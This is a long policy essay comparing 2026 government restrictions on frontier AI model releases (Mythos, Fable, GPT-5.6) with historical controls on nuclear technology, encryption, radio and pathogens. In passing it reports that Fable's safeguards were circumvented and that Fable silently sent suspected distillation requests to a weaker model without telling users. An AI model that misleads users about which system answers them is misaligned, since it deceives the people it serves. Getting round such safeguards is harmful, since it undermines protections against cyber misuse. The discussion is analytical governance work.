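OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model to the government for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

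In an extract published by Willison (2026), Ball argues that a company recovers much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 12-day delay uses up a tenth of it and a 30-day delay a quarter. Developers can avoid some of this loss by letting officials test a model while the developers finish their own tests. Ball also doubts that anyone would build a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that the government might approve.

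Ball was joining OpenAI that month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he had an interest in fewer delays. His economic argument also suggests a limit on escalation, because a government that wants its AI industry to stay ahead can't keep the best models from most customers for long without weakening that industry.

### Rules that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the review framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies but did not publish it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued in September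 to obtain the framework and the government's explanation of its legal authority.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) raised the same concern.

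The exclusion does not hurt every small developer, since most are far from building frontier models and the review reportedly leaves out open-weight models. But a company about to build its first frontier model can't tell investors what the government will require, or prepare for tests it hasn't seen. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider getting security clearances for their staff, which is easier for a company that already works with intelligence agencies.

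Secrecy also affects where the framework belongs on the scale, because certification (level 2) requires published standards. If developers can't see the standard, they can't show that they have met it, so officials have as much discretion as they would under level 3.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects to the companies' restrictions as well as the government's. Fable at first sent requests that looked like distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic made the switch visible two days later, after researchers complained. Stimson argues that restrictions like these let a few companies and agencies decide who gets powerful AI and what kinds of answers people receive, while drawing attention away from improving computer security. It expects open models to match Mythos within about a year in any case. It concedes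 that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind.

Stimson's argument is stronger about who makes decisions than about who has access. More people gained access during the spring, as Glasswing grew quickly and Fable gave the public a limited version of the same model. But they all depended on one company, and in June one department was able to cut them all off. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI. If other countries did the same, there would be more independent producers, as Frazier predicted when the United States restricted chips.

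### Licensing, politics or an emergency?

The table shows how access changed for users.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations chosen by Anthropic | 3 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organizations, after talks with the government | 3 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The general public | 0 |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | 3 for foreigners on paper |
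| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Listed American organizations | 4 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | 4 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The general public | 0 |
| 8 July | GPT-5.6 | Cleared for the general public | 0 |

The restrictions soon ended for most users. Ball and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress are more concerned about developers, who they think now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing system and complains that not even the administration knows what a company must do to comply. Conner makes a similar case in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Party loyalty does not explain their agreement, since Ball used to work for Trump and Conner works for a liberal think tank.

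There is some evidence that they are right. After Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, the government ordered it to restrict access. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a similar request. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but it knew about the order to Anthropic. If a company can expect an order when it refuses a request, the request is close to a level 3 licence, whatever section 3(c) rules out. This evidence is limited, however, because it includes only one refusal.

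Others see the June order as part of a feud between the government and Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed by Fable and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Other models with the same ability stayed on the market, which is suspicious. But officials may have feared that the technique would reveal more of what Fable could do, since its underlying model was far stronger than the others. The limits on GPT-5.6 also suggest that a grudge was not the only motive, because OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the Pentagon.

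Even if officials acted in good faith in June, others could abuse the same power. Conner imagines the government secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either happened, but with an unpublished standard, outsiders would struggle to detect either.

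The best argument for the order as an emergency measure is Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5, which it says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model with safeguards, and hundreds of millions of people could use it. Officials who had just learned of a hole in those safeguards had reason to act before they knew how serious it was. Conner accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the emergency argument justifies a pause of a few days better than it justifies an 18-day one, or a ban on foreigners that had no clear connection to the technical problem.

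*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to the earlier status quo under a "fragile truce". This reading, in which the government overreached and then corrected itself, is roughly true for Fable's users. But Higgs argued that a ratchet can be seen in the powers a government keeps after a crisis, and this government kept some. Anthropic's commitments to it remained, as did Lutnick's threat to bring the controls back.

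The sequence supports the critics' prediction only in part. After someone got around a company's safeguards, the government quickly imposed a stricter control, but it soon withdrew it. The more durable changes, the June order and the August framework, were responses to how capable Mythos was. Nobody is known to have got around GPT-5.6's safeguards before officials asked OpenAI to limit it. New capabilities therefore explain the move towards licensing better than circumvention does. The move did centralize decisions, because the government can now delay releases that several companies used to schedule themselves.

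### Proposals for a law

Many critics of the summer's events want Congress to limit the government's power over AI models without abolishing it. The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria for restricting a model and a way to appeal. The Commerce Department could act only on a written finding by the government's AI testing centre, CAISI. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The Fable order lasted 18 days, so the expiry date would not have shortened it, but an appeal might have. The proposal is close to level 2 with an emergency brake. It also deals with a side effect of the June order, since companies may stop reporting problems if their reports can lead to a shutdown.

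Conner wants a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address these issues. A law that only let officials stop a dangerous model after release would leave developers at level 0, or at level 1 if they had to notify the government before release. A law would put developers at level 3 if every release had to wait for an official's approval and the official could refuse a model that had passed its tests.

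Another bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This bill does not fit on the scale because nobody could lawfully have the technology. As with Barnett's proposed training ceiling, whoever decided which systems the ban covered would hold power.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that model evaluators would not need a licence. That would be level 1 or 2. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite. A single federal rule is simpler for companies, but it means fewer independent bodies making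 decisions.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The testing could work at level 2, but the power to block training would be level 3 unless the law defined "risky" precisely.

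David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible for testing and resident evaluators, because they would cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. It doesn't fit the waiting period well, because only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. The coalition that wrote to Trump in September had made the same accusation against the administration's own framework. Either accusation could be right, because large companies can benefit both from public rules that are expensive to follow and from secret rules that only they have seen.

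### December 2026

The review was still officially voluntary in December, and Congress had not made it compulsory. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) could not establish which models it covered in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Companies kept releasing stronger models to the public, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic had divided Glasswing into three levels of access, and security teams could apply for them.

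If the NSA did ask companies to pause their cryptography research, as the New York Times reported in early December, the government now influences the use of models in research as well as their release. Its agreements with companies would then matter more than the text of the June order.

A developer could test whether the review is voluntary by declining it and releasing a covered model anyway. If the government did nothing, that would be evidence against Ball and Conner's claim about licensing. Another export order would support their claim, and a court might then have to decide whether using a model counts as exporting it. A law that let officials refuse a model for unpublished reasons would make level 3 permanent, while published tests and a right of appeal would bring the system down to level 2. If the next president kept the arrangement, that would suggest it will last, since a president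 can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day.

None of this would show that fewer companies can build frontier models. That would require evidence that developers with the money and the chips gave up because they couldn't get through the review.

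## Why some controls stop halfway

The table compares ten controls on a scale from free access (0) to a single holder (5). If leaks always led to centralized power, the oldest controls would be near 5 by now.

| Control | Harm feared | Main circumvention | Level at start, at peak, now | Independent holders | Strongest demand, and its fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear war | Countries building their own | 5, 5, 4 | From 1 to 9 | World monopoly: rejected |
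| Uranium enrichment | Fuel for bombs | Secret plants, smuggled designs | 3, 3, 1–3 | More countries | Multinational ownership: rejected |
| Encryption | Secrecy for enemies and criminals | Free software, foreign products | 5, 5, 0–1 | From a few agencies to almost everyone | Police access to all products: rejected |
| Broadcasting | Interference | Stations choosing their own frequencies | 2, 5 in wartime, 3 | From about 600 stations to over 15,000 | Permanent Navy control: rejected |
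| Telephone equipment | Damage to the network | Attaching devices anyway | 5, 5, 2 | From one main supplier to many | Ban on outside devices: in force until 1968 |
| Dangerous pathogens | Attacks and accidents | Natural samples, unregistered laboratories | 0, 2–3, 2–3 | From 291 organizations (2015) to 230 (2024) | Closed group: adopted only for smallpox |
| Synthetic DNA | Pathogens made from scratch | Suppliers that don't screen | 0, 2, 2 | Unknown | Screening for all buyers: still before Congress |
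| AI chips | Chinese military and AI progress | Smuggling, rental, distillation | 0, 3, 0–3 by country | Fewer lawful buyers in China | Worldwide quotas: issued, then dropped |
| AI training | Dangerous models | Cheaper training, published weights | 0, 1, 0–1 | More developers | Worldwide ceiling: not adopted |
| AI model release | Cyberattacks | Getting past safeguards | 0, 4, 0 on paper | More users, but a new decision-maker | Compulsory licence: not adopted |

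Only nuclear weapons and smallpox have settled at level 4. Three controls began at level 5 and later loosened.

A fall in the number of holders doesn't always mean that a control is closing off access. The number of organizations registered with the Federal Select Agent Program fell from 291 in 2015 to 247 in 2019, but only to 230 by 2024. In 2024 the program approved seven new organizations, while three left.

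### Leaks that controllers can live with

A control should be more likely to stay at a middle level if its controllers can tolerate leaks. Pathogen rules are one example. When select agents kept turning up in unregistered laboratories, regulators proposed a requirement to report such discoveries (Federal Register, 2024). Controls on pirate radio are another example, since it does only local harm.

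The harm a leak could do doesn't fully determine how much leakage a government will accept. One nuclear bomb could kill hundreds of thousands of people, yet the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme, and countries can still run their own enrichment plants.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site, where they might also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not the result of a technical calculation. The two sides did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

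Daley expects a similar problem if the United States and China agree to monitor large AI training runs. A country that fears spying would give inspectors less access, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which would increase the fear of spying. Opponents of the test ban could point to a real loophole, because exploding a bomb in a large enough cavern muffles the signal, but they could also exaggerate how easy this was to do.

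Demands for control can therefore escalate before anyone has cheated, though in 1963 the result was a weaker treaty. Daley wants governments to test monitoring methods jointly before they take fixed positions, and to state openly how much uncertainty would remain. That would make it harder for opponents to keep raising the standard.

### Chokepoints and visibility

Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear weapons and advanced AI models both need physical inputs that few countries can produce. This scarcity probably helped a middle level of control over nuclear weapons last. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are also hard to move across borders unnoticed.

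Radio licensing, however, has lasted almost a century even though broadcasting has never had a chokepoint, since a hobbyist can build a transmitter. AI chips have one of the tightest chokepoints of any technology, but American policy on them reversed four times between April 2025 and May 2026.

Visibility may explain these cases better. A radio station has to send a signal that people can receive, and an inspector can trace that signal. A chip is easy to control at the factory but hard to find once it is in an unmarked building. Small centrifuge plants are also hard to find, and they worry inspectors more than any other part of the nuclear system.

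### Telling safe use from dangerous use

Telephone equipment moved from a monopoly to level 2 once the Federal Communications Commission had a test that separated harmless devices from harmful ones. Nuclear power has a partial equivalent, because a country can buy fuel and run it through an ordinary reactor without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium itself. Klyman and Piliero report that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. France extracts plutonium to make fuel for power stations, so the line between peaceful and dangerous technology is less clear than they suggest when they write that extraction has no peaceful purpose. But they are right that AI has no such line, since a model that helps chemists discover medicines might also help someone make a nerve agent.

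Controls on pathogens have lasted without such a test because regulators check the people who seek access instead. That is practical when only 8,902 people have approval. Checking 100 million users of an AI model the same way would take more than 11,000 times as many checks.

An AI company could limit the checks to people who need dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes this for virologists, who would get fuller answers after proving who they are and why they need them. This works only while the company controls access to the model.

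### Users who can fight back

Encryption is the clearest case of users defeating a control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) attributes the collapse of encryption controls to academic publication, open-source software and industry pressure. Open-weight AI models also have influential users. According to an industry letter published by Microsoft, open weights keep businesses from being locked in to a single supplier. This gives customers as well as developers a reason to oppose a ban.

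Victories in court are less reliable, because Congress can rewrite the statute a ruling rests on, as it did after the radio rulings against Herbert Hoover. Congress didn't have that option with Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, which rested on the constitutional right to free speech.

Whether a control is constitutional can remain unsettled for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict research into more efficient AI training, and discusses American legal precedents for secrecy. One is the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case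 after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine.

### Companies that gain from a licence

The established radio stations wanted discretionary licences in the 1920s and got them. Leading AI companies or their allies may have lobbied repeatedly for a ban on open-weight models, but without success. Lawfare repeats a claim from an anonymous Axios source "close to the Trump administration" that they lobby for one every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever asking for a ban, and OpenAI and Google signed the letter against one.

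Some controls may stop halfway because they face stronger opposition. Nvidia and Microsoft, two of the world's largest companies, argue for open weights, whereas nobody represented the people who might have started a radio station in 1930. DNA suppliers are another exception to the idea that incumbents use licences to keep out competitors. Many of them asked for compulsory screening, but the resulting policy leaves the market open to any supplier that meets the standard.

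### Substitutes abroad

Foreign competition helped end the encryption controls because customers could buy strong products from other countries. The same may be happening with AI models. Francis (2026) notes that Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer gave away, performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable, which the American government had recently taken off the market. But benchmark scores may not measure the abilities that worried officials. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that K3 probably lacks the dangerous hacking abilities of Claude Mythos.

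Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate foreign competition. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner discussed a deal to supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Companies argued that China would supply them if the United States refused, but Toner said this was unrealistic given what China could make.

A foreign substitute can even lead to a stricter rule, as John Brinkley's Mexican radio station did. The outcome also depends on whether foreign governments keep allowing the substitute. Transformer predicted that China would reach dangerous capabilities within about six months of K3 and would then have the same reasons as the United States to withhold weights. Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 fit that prediction. If both countries held back their strongest models, each could enforce a moderate control more easily, much as nuclear suppliers could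 once the superpowers cooperated.

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but there are only ten controls to compare. That is too few to show which condition matters most, although leak tolerance and visibility seem to explain more than the others.

The longest-lasting middle-level controls also let most people who want to run a power station, a radio station or a pathogen laboratory do so lawfully if they accept the conditions, which gives them something to lose by cheating. Encryption exporters had much less to gain by complying in the early 1990s, because foreign customers wanted strong ciphers and the rules mostly let companies sell only weak ones.

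### Resilience as a way out

Governments can also reduce the damage that leaks do, which makes leaks easier to tolerate. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extraordinary restrictions seem necessary because this work has been neglected. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products.

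Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. Such measures are tempting because they are easy to start. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. To make the country more resilient, Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their security. Without that work, restricting a dangerous model looks like the only option when one appears. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this restriction to fail within months, which leads to calls for another.

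In this explanation of escalation, which differs from the critics' usual one, leaks lead to stricter control because the government has prepared no other response. Some recent evidence fits this explanation. The Stimson Center points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027 while it was building a system to review AI models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that attention to the newest models may leave basic problems, such as weak passwords and phishing, unaddressed. Neither source shows that the restrictions caused the neglect, and the administration could have wanted to cut the agency anyway.

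Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that automatically finds security flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. Such tools have been better than people at parts of this work for years, and anyone can download them. They ended up helping defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were painful, with 15-year-olds able to knock major shopping sites offline. The defenders' advantage also depends on someone fixing each flaw, and weaknesses in the human body can't be fixed as quickly as those in software.

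Some supporters of resilience want to use it alongside restriction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to limits on what AI systems can do. Toner also accepts short delays.

Toner distinguishes between two goals. A government may want to control whichever models are most advanced at the time, which need ever more computing power, or it may want to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from terrorists. A fixed ability gets cheaper every year, so restriction can only delay its spread. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and the day it becomes widely available. Restriction lengthens the buffer by delaying that day, and better testing does so by making the forecast earlier.

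Suppose testers can foresee a dangerous capability six months before a frontier model has it, and open models catch up nine months after that. That leaves a buffer of 15 months to prepare defences. The new American rules on DNA screening will take full effect 29 months after President Trump asked for them. A defence that took as long would not be ready until 14 months after the buffer ran out.

The restriction has to last longer or the government has to work faster. Lawfare recommends hiring more technical experts, preparing for new kinds of misuse, and agreeing on a standard way to evaluate open models before the next emergency. Toner admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. She doesn't apply the argument to the danger of AI systems escaping human control, which society has no experience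 of adapting to.

### Why resilience may need some restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most. A new virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment. Power grids and water systems often run old software that operators can't switch off to update, and sometimes the company that wrote it no longer exists. For technologies that can do both good and harm, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that people share them widely if they favour defenders, and that governments limit them if they favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

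The rule is sensible, but it is hard to decide which kind of technology an AI model is, because the same model can favour defenders in software that updates itself every week and attackers in a water plant that nobody has updated for ten years.

A stronger reason for some restriction is that defenders need time to install their defences, even if they will eventually win, and nobody can recall a published model. Toner agrees with this much. Her dispute with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is mostly about whether to restrict access indefinitely or for a year or two.

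Resilience measures can be intrusive too. If making a dangerous virus became cheap enough, screening DNA orders would not be enough, and governments might want to watch every laboratory.

*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a middle position. It proposes starting with controls on physical steps such as ordering DNA, because these work whether AI models are open or closed. Defenders would get new models before others do. Other restrictions would depend on how hard a decision is to reverse, so a company would face a stricter test for publishing weights than for selling online access, which it can withdraw. The post concedes that this plan would fail against a weapon that could be made quickly and cheaply at home.

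It also points to a drawback of delaying public releases. If a company keeps using a model internally while everyone else waits, it gains an advantage and outsiders get less warning of what is coming. A rule that delays only the release can therefore concentrate power even if it makes misuse less likely.

### Several powers instead of one

*Superintelligence Strategy* tries to combine restriction with a guarantee against monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could steal its models, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its data centres with malware or, as a last resort, bomb them. Because each country knows this, none should be willing to try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of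 mutual assured destruction.

The plan's restrictions target terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences, with exemptions for trusted buyers who reported every resale. Governments would agree to ban the release of open models as capable as an expert virologist. AI developers would face compulsory tests of their safeguards, and legal liability if someone used their models to cause great harm. They would not need a licence, because good safety practice changes too quickly for officials to keep up.

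Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't try to hide American models from China, because the security needed could take years and would mean removing the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies. They also accept that some chips will get past the controls. Their system allows more leakage than the comparison with uranium suggests.

The plan explains why one country might fail to get a monopoly, much as the Soviet Union prevented one in 1946, but it doesn't prevent a closed group of great powers from forming. Some of the proposed chips would stop working unless they regularly received permission from their supplier, so whoever controlled the supplier could switch off other people's computers.

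Toner also points out that tracking AI chips can reveal a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them, which helps great powers watch each other, but can't stop a terrorist from putting eight in a basement. Sabotage can make a program harder to monitor. The attacks on Iran damaged its enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of its uranium. A threat to attack dangerous AI projects is less stabilizing if carrying it out leaves everyone less sure where the remaining projects are.

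### War, lobbying and the wish for a monopoly

Leaks may not be the main reason that controls tighten. The next table compares leaks with other explanations for seven cases in which governments tightened a rule.

| Stricter rule | Did it follow circumvention? | Best rival explanation | Fewer holders or decision-makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy control of radio, 1917 | No | War | Yes, until soon after the war |
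| Radio Act, 1927 | Yes | Lobbying | Fewer stations at first, many more later |
| Nuclear supplier guidelines, 1978 | Yes | Better relations between the superpowers | Sellers coordinated, but more states later got the bomb |
| Wider nuclear inspection, 1997 | Yes | The Gulf War, which exposed Iraq's programme | No |
| Pathogen laws, 2001–02 | No | The anthrax letters | Unknown, since yearly figures begin in 2015 |
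| Chip rules, 2023–25 | Yes | Rivalry with China | Fewer lawful buyers in China |
| Order against Fable 5, 2026 | Yes | A feud with Anthropic | Yes for 18 days, and the government kept some influence |

Five of the seven cases came after people had circumvented the controls, which suggests that leaks matter, though each also has a plausible rival explanation. None of the five produced a lasting monopoly.

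Wars and attacks are the best explanation where nobody had evaded a rule. In an older example from Kapoor and Narayanan, terrorist bombings that followed the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. Rivalry between states can also keep a control in place for decades. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which *Sovereign by necessity?* describes as part of the tradition behind the 2025 rule on AI chips. Each member could veto another's sale, a power that members lack in the arrangement that replaced COCOM after the Cold War. The controls loosened because the Soviet bloc had collapsed, although smuggling had been a problem throughout.

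Lobbying explains the Radio Act and AT&T's couplers better than it explains the nuclear or pathogen rules. Lobbying can also loosen controls, as it often did for chip sellers and software exporters.

Many of the most extreme demands came from officials who wanted a monopoly from the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that a new technology can briefly make such plans possible, as nuclear energy did in 1946. The American Navy sought a monopoly on radio before broadcasting began. In these cases, the demand came before the leaks. It usually failed because officials couldn't impose the monopoly on a rival country, an industry or Congress.

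The events of 2026 suggest that officials also gained discretion because Congress had written too few rules. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific legal power to stop Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and no stated threshold for when it would object. It relied on Anthropic's wish to avoid a worse relationship, an improvisation that Transformer blames on the lack of proper regulation. The Stimson Center adds that officials can use such discretion to punish a company for other disputes. The telephone case partly supports the idea that rules limit discretion, since published standards left AT&T with less power to decide which devices to allow. But a law can also grant discretion, as the Radio Act did.

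### What the choice of cases hides

Public fights are overrepresented among the cases, and users who can start a fight are also more likely to win it. As a result, retreat from controls looks more common than it is, and intermediate regimes that exist without a public fight look rarer than they are.

A list built around disputes will also tend to miss cases of complete centralization that few people contest, such as limits on who can keep smallpox. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where companies can sue the government, newspapers can publish leaks, and elections can remove the officials who imposed a control. A government without those limits might keep tightening controls where American officials gave up.

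Another weakness of the conditions is that they come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so they are bound to fit those cases to some extent. A fairer test would choose a set of controls, such as every new export control adopted in a given year, before their outcomes are known and follow them all for several decades.

Even the count depends on how one divides the cases. Nuclear weapons and uranium enrichment are one closed group and one intermediate regime if counted separately, but a single mixed case if combined.

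### Does AI break the pattern?

Encryption software was also free to copy, and its export controls collapsed. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes this as a close parallel with frontier AI and adds that experts can carry their knowledge to another country. But strong encryption mostly protected its users, while a model that helps someone make a weapon endangers everyone else, so governments may tolerate far fewer leaks.

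AI costs also fall much faster than enrichment costs did. The nuclear suppliers published their guidelines four years after India's nuclear test, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's members agreed on wider inspections six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. At that pace, open models could catch up with the previous frontier five to eight times in the four years the nuclear suppliers took to publish their guidelines.

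A slow legislature can't keep tightening controls that quickly, but an official with broad discretion can. The Commerce Department restricted Fable three days after its release, while the new DNA screening policy took 18 months. Rapid change may therefore push AI controls towards level 3, where officials decide case by case, even if it also makes each restriction less effective.

The nuclear comparison remains useful for the newest models, which still need enormous data centres to train, but is much weaker for older models that fit on a personal computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that nuclear-style inspection is no longer enough once people can run capable models on local hardware, because nobody can see what they do with them.

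Governments also start from a different position with AI, because private companies developed it first. Governments once had a monopoly on the atomic bomb and a near-monopoly on modern cryptography, and lost both. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. A government that wanted a monopoly on AI would have to take the technology away from some of the world's richest companies, which is harder than refusing to share it.

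*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that publishing a model may do little to decentralize power if only a few organizations can afford to run it at scale. A person with a downloaded model and one server can't match a company that runs a better model on 100,000 chips. Much of that advantage comes from the price of computing and would remain even if every access restriction disappeared.
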